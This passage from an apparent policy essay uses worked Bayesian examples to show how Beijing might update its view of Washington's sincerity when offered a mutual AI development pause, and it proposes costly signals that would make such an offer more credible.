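Beijing can also learn about Washington's motives from an offer by Washington to stop its own work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing first sees a 20% chance that Washington is sincerely alarmed and an 80% chance that it only wants to slow China down. If a sincere government would make the offer 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, the offer raises Beijing's estimate of sincerity from 20% to 60%.

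The effect would be smaller if an insincere government also had reason to make the offer. An equal pause would preserve America's six-month lead, so a government that only wanted to stay ahead might well propose one. If it would do so 40% of the time, the offer would raise Beijing's estimate to only 27%. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to combine pressure with a mutual deal.

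Washington could make its warning more convincing by giving up part of its lead. For instance, it could stop its own laboratories a month before China had to stop, or ease some chip restrictions once inspectors had arrived. Because either step would shrink the American lead, Beijing would find it hard to explain as a trap, and an American president would find it hard to defend in Congress.
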